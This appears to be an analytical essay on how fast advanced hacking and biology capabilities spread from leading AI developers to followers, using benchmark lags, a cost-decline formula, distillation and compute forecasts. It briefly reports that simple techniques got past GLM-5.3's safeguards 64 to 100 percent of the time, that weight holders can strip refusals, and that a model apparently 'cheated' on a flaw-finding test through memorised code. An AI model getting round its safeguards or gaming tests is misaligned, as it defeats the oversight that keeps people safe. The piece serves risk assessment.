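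OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and that both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short tests. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 percent on a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6. But on ExploitBench, where models build attacks on known Chrome flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2. So OpenAI matched part of Mythos Preview's ability within 16 days but was still behind on building attacks. By July it had also released the GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High in hacking.

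The open-weight developers were further behind. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, well under half of Mythos Preview's score. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on preliminary hacking tests. Another Chinese company, 360, said in June that its flaw-finding system was equivalent to Mythos, but nobody had independently verified this. The system combines AI models with security data and automated tools, so even if the claim is right, it may be weak evidence that 360 can train such a model itself.

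Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said the model was good enough at hacking to justify holding back the weights for about two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives the company's own scores, which were unverified at the time. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, slightly more than the 83.8 that Z.ai reported for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. GLM-5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench compared with 78.0.

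GLM-5.3 came two months after GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says it used the same base model for both. The improvement came from further training on longer and more varied tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), this training included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. A developer that is already close can therefore close much of the remaining gap without training a new model from scratch.

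Outside testers broadly confirmed the jump. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Anthropic made the most direct comparison with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

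On a second, internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had not succeeded on any. Anthropic also tried a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome. It combined them into a working attack after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, at a cost of $20.40.

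Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had decided to restrict its own model, so it has some interest in showing that an unrestricted rival is dangerous. But Z.ai's own results support the comparison. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 percent CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 has not caught up on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 scenarios that require planning an attack in several stages, and it completed three of them at least once (Pogorelec 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

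Z.ai's own timed test fits this pattern. In two hours, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 181. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 and Mythos 5 another 66. GLM-5.2 was also further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on AISI's short tasks. Followers seem to match leaders on short, well-defined tasks sooner than on sustained work. An attack on a national scale would probably need a lot of sustained work.

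By Anthropic's ExploitBench comparison, the lag was just over four months, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview to that of GLM-5.3. The open release of GLM-5.3 came a couple of weeks later. Epoch's figure is six to seven months. If Epoch counts back from August, that would place GLM-5.3 at about the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

The two results may be closer than they look. Frontier hacking ability jumped in April, so a model that falls slightly short of Mythos Preview is matched with February's leading models rather than Mythos Preview, which adds two months to its measured lag.

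The safeguards on GLM-5.3 provide little protection. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, but the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. People who have the weights can also weaken the model's refusals while keeping most of its ability.

Still, only one open-weight developer appears to have reached this level. CAISI, Epoch and Irregular all ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Two months earlier, the best open-weight model was its predecessor, which scored zero on Anthropic's second test. If Lambert and Anthropic are right about GLM-5.3, three developers had reached Mythos Preview's level within about four months of its announcement, which is quick for the third developer, though three is far fewer than 24.

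### What the measurements leave out

All these lags are measured from the day a leading model became public, but its developer had it earlier. The true lag between two developers is the published lag, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. For example, if the leader kept its model private for three months and the follower for one, a published lag of four months means a true lag of six.

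Comparisons that leave out the strongest restricted models, such as Mythos Preview, also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. When CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, it compared the most capable *publicly released* American and Chinese models.

Some tests also overstate the ability of followers that train for them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, which is what CyberGym measures, so it makes sense that the model did best on that test. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could spot flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by giving the model an early clue and sometimes only by supporting a finding it had already reached. Irregular has seen closed models do this as well, so memorisation inflates everyone's scores to some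 extent and isn't clear evidence that estimates of GLM-5.3's lag are too short.

CAISI found a similar problem in ordinary programming. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On CAISI's own test, which no developer could have trained on, the model was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

This objection is weaker for hacking than for general ability. If a company trains a model to find security flaws and it becomes good at that, attackers can use the skill even if the model is mediocre at everything else. The training would be useless to them only if the model had just memorised answers, because real targets contain flaws that nobody has published.

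Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, with suitable instructions, tools and time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when testers left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimates them slightly.

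A determined attacker could also let a model use more tokens than the testers do. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress, longer than most of the lags in the table.

Leading models benefit from larger budgets too, but open-weight models are often cheaper to run. One full attempt at an AISI simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra attempts would help only on tasks that the weaker model sometimes completes, not on a network where it always stalls at the same step.

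The tests are also becoming too easy for the leading models. AISI says that without the token limit on its short tasks, the newest models would succeed too often for it to estimate their time horizons reliably. Once leaders score nearly 100 percent, the measured gap between them and followers can only shrink, even if the leaders are still improving quickly. AISI's harder simulated networks don't have this problem yet, which is another reason to take seriously the longer lags it found there.

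I expect the best open-weight developer to take about four to seven months to match a new level of hacking ability, and somewhat longer for sustained attacks.

 That estimate covers only the strongest follower.

### The tenth and the twentieth developer

Epoch's general index includes scores and release dates for individual models, which allows a rough count of developers. GPT-5, which scored 150.0, is a useful reference point because it came out long enough ago for others to have caught up. The table lists models from other developers that scored at least 149.8, since the uncertainty in the scores makes 149.8 a tie with GPT-5.

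| Developer | Model | Score | Released | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | November 2025 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | November 2025 | 4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | April 2026 | 8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | April 2026 | 8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | April 2026 | 8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | April 2026 | 8 |

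At least seven developers had reached GPT-5's general level within nine months. DeepSeek was probably an eighth, since CAISI put its V4 Pro eight months behind the leading models in April 2026, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. There may have been others, because Epoch mainly tests prominent models.

Google and Anthropic, which were already at or near the frontier, took three to four months to match GPT-5, and several other developers took about eight. Meta's model was well above GPT-5's level when it appeared, and only about two months behind the leading models of February.

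The number of developers following the leaders has been growing for some time. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that an increasing number of Chinese companies were developing models near the open-weight frontier. But eight developers in nine months does not imply 24 in 27 months, because the companies in the table are among the best funded in the field. The next 16 may be much slower or may never try to catch up.

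It took about four years for 29 organisations to train models with more computation than GPT-3, according to an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. The number with a model as *capable* as GPT-3 probably grew faster, because matching it got cheaper each year. But GPT-3 was far cheaper to match than a frontier model of 2026.

### The lag in biology

We can't assume that the hacking lags also hold for biology. AISI says its results support no inferences about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, and didn't check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, which is evidence about its safeguards but not about its skill.

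GLM-5.2 was not far behind the leading American models on tests of textbook science. It scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 92.9 for Mythos Preview. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style problems in the same subjects, it scored 74.5 percent, while the leading American models scored between 79 and 83. But neither test measures how well a model can help a novice with laboratory work.

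By the end of April 2026, about eight developers had models at GPT-5's general level. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology when it released the model, so if ability in biology keeps pace with general ability, roughly eight developers had models at that level. Only two have declared such a level.

Ability in biology may lag behind general ability. Z.ai's jump in hacking came from training aimed at hacking, and plenty of customers will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software. Fewer are likely to pay for help with virology, so followers have less reason to train for it. A developer can also leave the most dangerous material out of its training data. However, much of what OpenAI's biology tests measure is the ability to work out why an experiment failed. That ability probably draws on the same reasoning as other scientific work and may improve without special effort.

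SecureBio's virology test could directly measure how long other developers take to match the leaders in biology, as AISI's 70 tasks do for hacking. Each developer's lag would be the time between o3's release and the release of that developer's first model to match o3's score of 43.8 percent.

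## Why do capabilities spread, and how many developers can afford to follow?

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how falling costs like this affect who can reach a given level of ability.

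In their model, a developer spends an amount of money i on an amount of computing b to produce a trained model with performance p. Hardware prices determine how much computing the money buys, so b = f_h(i). Algorithms determine how much performance the computing yields, so p = f_a(b). Both functions improve over time, because chips do more computing per dollar (about twice as much every two years for machine learning processors) and newer algorithms get more performance from the same amount of computing.

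These improvements make any given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move on to levels that nobody has reached, which is called the performance effect.

In one example, three developers have large, moderate and tiny budgets, and at first none of them can afford to develop an unnamed "Capability X". As training gets cheaper, the developer with the large budget reaches X first, then the one with the moderate budget, and finally the one with the tiny budget, which is what an individual might have. By then the first developer is far past X and may have discovered several new capabilities.

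Dangerous capabilities can spread even if the leading developers never lose their lead, because an attacker can use any model that provides enough help, however much better the best model is. The lead matters mainly for defence, since the leaders' stronger models might find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity but are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

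Cost may never have been much of a barrier to developing specialised biology models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The rest of this section is about general models, which are far more expensive.

### How long a poorer developer waits

Suppose that the first developer to reach a dangerous level spends C on training, a follower can spend B, and the cost of reaching that level falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is C/g^t. The follower can afford it once this equals B, which happens when g^t = C/B. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

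t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. A follower with $5 million would have a twentieth of that (C/B = 20). If the cost of training an equivalent model falls threefold each year, the follower could afford it after about 2.7 years. The wait would be about 1.7 years if the cost falls sixfold each year, and 1.1 years if it falls sixteenfold.

| First developer's cost ÷ follower's budget | Wait in years at g = 3 | At g = 6 | At g = 16 |
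|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Large differences in budget lead to much smaller differences in waiting time. Each tenfold difference adds the same number of years, so a developer with a thousandth of the leader's money waits only three times as long as one with a tenth. The wait is shorter if the follower's budget grows. If the cost falls threefold a year (g = 3) and the follower's budget doubles every year, a follower that starts with a twentieth of the leader's budget waits 1.7 years, the same as if its budget stayed fixed and the cost fell sixfold a year.

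The formula assumes that money is the only obstacle and that everyone can use the latest methods. Neither assumption is quite true, but the formula is a useful starting point.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

The ImageNet figures imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The rate was similar for language models. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

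Most researchers estimate how much the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen, rather than how much the price has fallen. They usually take one of two approaches, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some pick a level of ability, plot the least compute that any model used to reach it at each date, and draw a line through the points. Others fit a statistical model to data on many AI models' abilities, training compute and release dates.

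Either way, they need to compare models released years apart, which is hard because tests soon become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using a method similar to the item response theory that CAISI uses.

The main estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year. A different statistical method gave an estimate of twentyfold.

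*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) concerns followers more directly. In this analysis for MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, Aaron Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how quickly the computing needed for an *already achieved* ability falls. Catch-up may be faster because a strong model can produce training data for weaker ones and other developers now know that the ability is achievable. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found that the computing needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or 57 as a weighted average.

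| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch researchers, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2–50 |
| Scher, 2025, as measured | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | – |
| Scher, 2025, expected over the following year | 20 | 2–200 |

The first three ranges are 95 percent intervals, and the last is an 80 percent interval.

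The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Scher's figures include post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. His figures also reflect some of the savings followers make by training on stronger models' outputs.

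The data are also poor. Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, so researchers often have only a handful of models at each level of ability. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing. A trend line through those two models would imply that the computing required falls fivefold every month, or by a factor of 244 million a year, which is implausible. Scher's own estimates of the yearly fall range from a factor of 2 to about 30,000, depending on the level of ability.

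A commenter on Scher's post argued that two models that were unusually inefficient for their size, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, had inflated the estimates of progress. The commenter withdrew this objection after Scher removed both models and the average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models for well-known tests, but predicted that the computing needed to match a leading DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year.

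*Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* describes a subtler problem. If the developers with the most computing power in any given year also have the best algorithms, a researcher who compares large and small models will credit some of the algorithms' benefit to computing power, and so underestimate how fast algorithms are improving. If the developers with the least computing power have the best algorithms, the researcher will overestimate it. Epoch AI acknowledges that correcting for this bias might make the growth rate in one of its own estimates as much as nine times slower.

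Small developers may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would be more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

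If this is right, developers get much of the measured progress by training at a larger scale, which a small follower can't do. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating a trend to 100,000 times as much compute. Better training data may explain much of the progress instead, and its benefits may depend less on scale.

The Epoch AI analysis offers a guess that the computing needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. A follower with one-twentieth of the money would then wait about 1.3 years, with a range of nine months to more than four years. Cheaper hardware shortens these waits somewhat. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, a threefold yearly fall in computing becomes a fall of about 4.2 times in cost, and the same follower's wait drops from 2.7 years to 2.1.

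### Why the strongest followers take only months

The formula seems to conflict with the measured lags of about four to eight months. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A tenfold gap should take ten months to close even at g = 16, and more than two years at g = 3. Closing it in six months would require g = 100, and closing it in four months would require g = 1,000.

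One explanation is that the follower can spend less than C. Most of a leading company's computing goes to experiments, many of which fail. A follower that knows roughly what worked can skip some of these experiments, and can also train on the leader's outputs. If these savings cut the follower's cost fivefold, the tenfold gap shrinks to twofold, and the wait falls to about eight months at g = 3 and five months at g = 6, which is close to what testers have measured.

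A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget still faces a 20-fold gap after a fivefold saving, and closing it would take 1.7 to 2.7 years at the same two rates. The measured lags don't reflect this wait because they cover only the first follower to catch up, which is likely to be well funded, good at copying, or lucky.

The leader may also have spent more than it needed to. If a company makes up for weak algorithms with a huge amount of computing, others can match its model cheaply, as they probably did with Grok 3, but matching an efficient leader takes longer.

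The lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides the history of language models into three periods, based on early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). At the start of each period, a leading company pulled ahead with an advance, and then others worked out what it had done and closed the gap. An average lag may therefore understate how long followers take just after a new kind of advance.

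### Copying the leaders

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, can save a follower a lot of computing. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the ability of the language model BERT and took 3 percent as much computing to train. But BERT was a small model with limited uses, so this result may be weak evidence of how well distillation works on a frontier model.

DeepSeek provided more recent evidence when it used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models. R1 scored 97.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent on the same tests. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, still scored 83.9 percent on MATH but only 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing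 would give about 25 percent.

In this case, skill at mathematics survived compression much better than knowledge of science did. Epoch AI likewise finds that distillation saves far more computing on MATH, a mathematics test, than on GPQA, a science test, and that the savings are largest for narrow abilities. Hacking skill may therefore be easier to copy than biology knowledge, since a developer can train for hacking specifically and check automatically whether an attack worked. But the evidence comes from one family of models, and neither test measures a dangerous skill.

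Epoch AI's other examples suggest that distillation saves less when a model has to be good at many things. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training text. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the full versions but often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. The author tentatively guesses that distillation can shrink the gap by a factor of several, but not enough to close a tenfold gap.

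Followers seem to have plenty of model output to distil from. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling from its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's output, and about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1.

But a developer can only distil a model it can use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted defenders, so Z.ai presumably couldn't train on its outputs. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview on one hacking test about four months later, though Z.ai might have learned from other companies' public models. Distillation also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures, so followers have to do some reinforcement learning themselves.

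Followers can copy methods as well as outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited information about how it worked. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times that. Just knowing that something is possible probably helps, because a follower can then fund an approach it would otherwise have considered too risky.

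Leading AI developers publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think leading developers' methods now spread mainly through employees who change jobs. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Mistral, for instance, already knows which approaches failed.

Published methods and staff moves also help the leading developers, who read the same papers and can offer higher salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Followers still have a lot to work out for themselves. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy existing methods.

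Theft gives an actor a model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues warn that a competitor, a state or a major terrorist group might steal the weights of a highly capable model and gain its capabilities immediately. A thief who retrains the model to be more dangerous also becomes a developer, probably without anyone else knowing.

### Starting from someone else's weights

A developer can avoid most of the training cost by starting with an open-weight model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into the smaller models in the example above, it started with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models and had to pay only for the additional training.

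Such training can take little computing. By a standard approximation, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 4 billion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model, more than 4,000 times as much. Producing the 4 billion tokens, running experiments and doing reinforcement learning would take more computing, but the total could still be a tiny fraction of what Alibaba used.

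Suppose an open-weight model is just below a hacking threshold, and the extra training needed to reach the threshold costs 2 percent as much as training the model from scratch. A developer that can afford only that 2 percent could start immediately, but if it had to train from scratch, it would have to wait 2.2 years at g = 6. One release could therefore increase the number of developers able to follow from a few to dozens.

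The 2 percent figure is invented, but the jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai says share a base model, shows that the general idea is realistic. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2's weights, so in principle another developer could have made the same improvement. In practice, that developer would have needed suitable training tasks and people who knew how to use them, and it's not clear how many companies have both.

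Smaller companies can build on strong open models only while other developers keep releasing them, and developers change their minds about doing so. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. By April 2026 Meta, once a leading advocate of open weights, also seemed to be backing away from them, though it reportedly planned to offer open versions of its next models eventually. Baidu, by contrast, moved towards open releases after the success of R1. If all the developers near the frontier closed their models, smaller companies would have to work from older and weaker ones.

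A company that fine-tunes a model already past the threshold isn't counted as another developer, so the count grows fastest when an open-weight model is slightly below the threshold and many companies can fine-tune it past.

### How many developers have the computing power?

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, about the scale of GPT-4. Only 12 organisations made them: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Inflection, ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei and Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. Three of the models generate video rather than text.

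A little over two years after GPT-4's release, 12 organisations had trained models on that scale. There may have been more, since Epoch found another 22 models that it couldn't confidently place below that scale. Epoch inferred many of the compute figures from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The list also shows that training compute is a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on it, although all three have since matched, or probably matched, GPT-5's general ability. DeepSeek's R1 used less than half of the 10^25 FLOP needed to qualify. Aramco and Inflection are on the list, but neither is a leading developer today.

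Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how such lists will grow. They start with the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assume that 30 to 40 percent of it goes to training models for release. They then divide that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

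Their forecast is for the number of models, so the table below also gives a rough number of developers, assuming the ratio on Epoch's list stays at 2.75 models per organisation.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval) | Developers, roughly | Models above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval) | Developers, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 16 | 7 (3–11) | 3 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 28 | 24 (12–38) | 9 |
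| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 43 | 47 (27–81) | 17 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 60 | 81 (45–148) | 29 |

The developer counts are probably too high in the later years. Established companies release new models every year, so the number of models per developer is likely to rise, and the totals still include companies that have given up. But the underlying database covers only notable models and misses some smaller developers.

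The forecast did well in its first few months. Kumar and Manning expected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to grow from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later. That implies about 34 by mid-2025, and Epoch counted 33. This is only a short test, and nobody appears to have published a full count for 2026. The forecast's intervals also contain every count from 2020 to 2023, but this is weaker evidence because Kumar and Manning used data from those years to build the forecast.

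Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses another method and forecasts a similar figure, about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The similarity isn't strong confirmation, because both forecasts use Epoch's database. When Epoch varies its assumptions about investment and the number of companies that keep up, its forecast ranges from 10 to 80 models by 2027. Epoch counts R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, as one model because they share a pre-training run. The count therefore omits companies that retrain someone else's model, which is a serious gap when estimating how many developers can follow.

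The number of models near the frontier barely grows in either forecast. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, from 2025 to 2028. Epoch's middle scenario has 11 in 2030. A few rich companies stay close to the frontier while the number of models past any fixed threshold grows, as we would expect from the access and performance effects.

The table understates that climb, because the computing needed for a given ability falls each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP at first and the requirement falls tenfold a year, then a year later a developer needs only 10^25 FLOP, and the potential followers are the developers in the larger column. If the requirement falls threefold a year (g = 3), reaching that point takes about two years.

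Eventually, counting developers with large computers might stop making sense. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers what would happen if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that does 10^14 useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10^21 in a year, and a model that needs 10^26 would take about 30,000 times as many. Under the formula, that gap would close in about nine years for g = 3 and four and a half for g = 10. The trend can't safely be extended that far, especially if efficiency gains shrink at small scales.

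### What slows followers down

Frontier models are getting more expensive even as older abilities get cheaper. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million and GPT-4 up to $100 million, and the computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In Epoch's middle scenario, the largest training run uses a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030.

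Growth in the leaders' training compute delays followers in matching future abilities, but not those that already exist. Suppose the leaders' compute keeps growing fivefold a year while a follower's stays the same. Counted from when an ability first appears, the follower's wait will be longer for one that appears a year from now than for one that appears today. The difference is about 1.5 years if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year (g = 3), or seven months if it falls sixteenfold (g = 16). The leaders' future spending won't make the biology and hacking abilities they had in 2026 more expensive to match.

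Access to chips and electricity is also very unequal. The leading American companies will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of processors. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, which probably makes computing cheaper for them than for their customers. Chinese developers are subject to American export controls, and China's own chip industry is still behind. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

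So far, though, the chip shortage hasn't made Chinese models fall steadily further behind. Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap in computing power has stayed roughly constant and doubts that it will narrow much in the next two or three years, although smuggling and renting chips abroad could help Chinese companies. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on important tests, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out. Those tests covered general ability, so they don't show that Amodei was wrong about hacking.

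Post-training could become a larger obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A follower that wants a model to carry out a long attack may need similar environments, which distillation won't provide. Nobody knows how quickly post-training is getting cheaper, because companies publish too little about it. If its cost is falling more slowly than that of pre-training, the waits in the first table are too short for capabilities that depend on it.

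Some followers will also drop out. Inflection trained two models about the scale of GPT-4, but in 2024 most of its staff left for Microsoft. In Epoch's conservative scenario, investment stalls after disappointing results and only one or two developers keep building the largest models. This would slow the arrival of new dangerous abilities more than the spread of existing ones, which are much cheaper to match.

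Demand for cheaper models helps developers who trail the frontier. The head of Kong, a software company, told Axios that the use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive", and Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. A developer can therefore make money without being near the frontier, and the programming ability that its customers want is also useful for hacking.

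## When do forecasters expect dozens of developers to get there?

Nobody appears to have published a dated forecast of the 24th crossing, for either hacking or biology. The closest are forecasts by Kumar and Manning and by Epoch AI of how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute, but compute is a poor guide to dangerous ability. Other forecasters have predicted parts of the event, such as when attackers will get a strong hacking model, or when a model will first help novices make biological weapons. The dates in some of those forecasts have passed, so we can check them before attempting an estimate.

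### Forecasts about hacking

The only dated forecast of the *number* of developers seems to be in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's post of 2 June 2026 about the programme that gives vetted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between 2 December 2026 and 2 June 2027. That period has only just begun. So far two other developers, OpenAI and Z.ai, have probably reached Mythos Preview's level.

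Anthropic didn't define "many", and whether its forecast comes true will depend on the definition. If "many" means five other companies, the total would be six, and the present number would have to double by June. If it means ten others, the total would be eleven, and the number would have to double about every three months.

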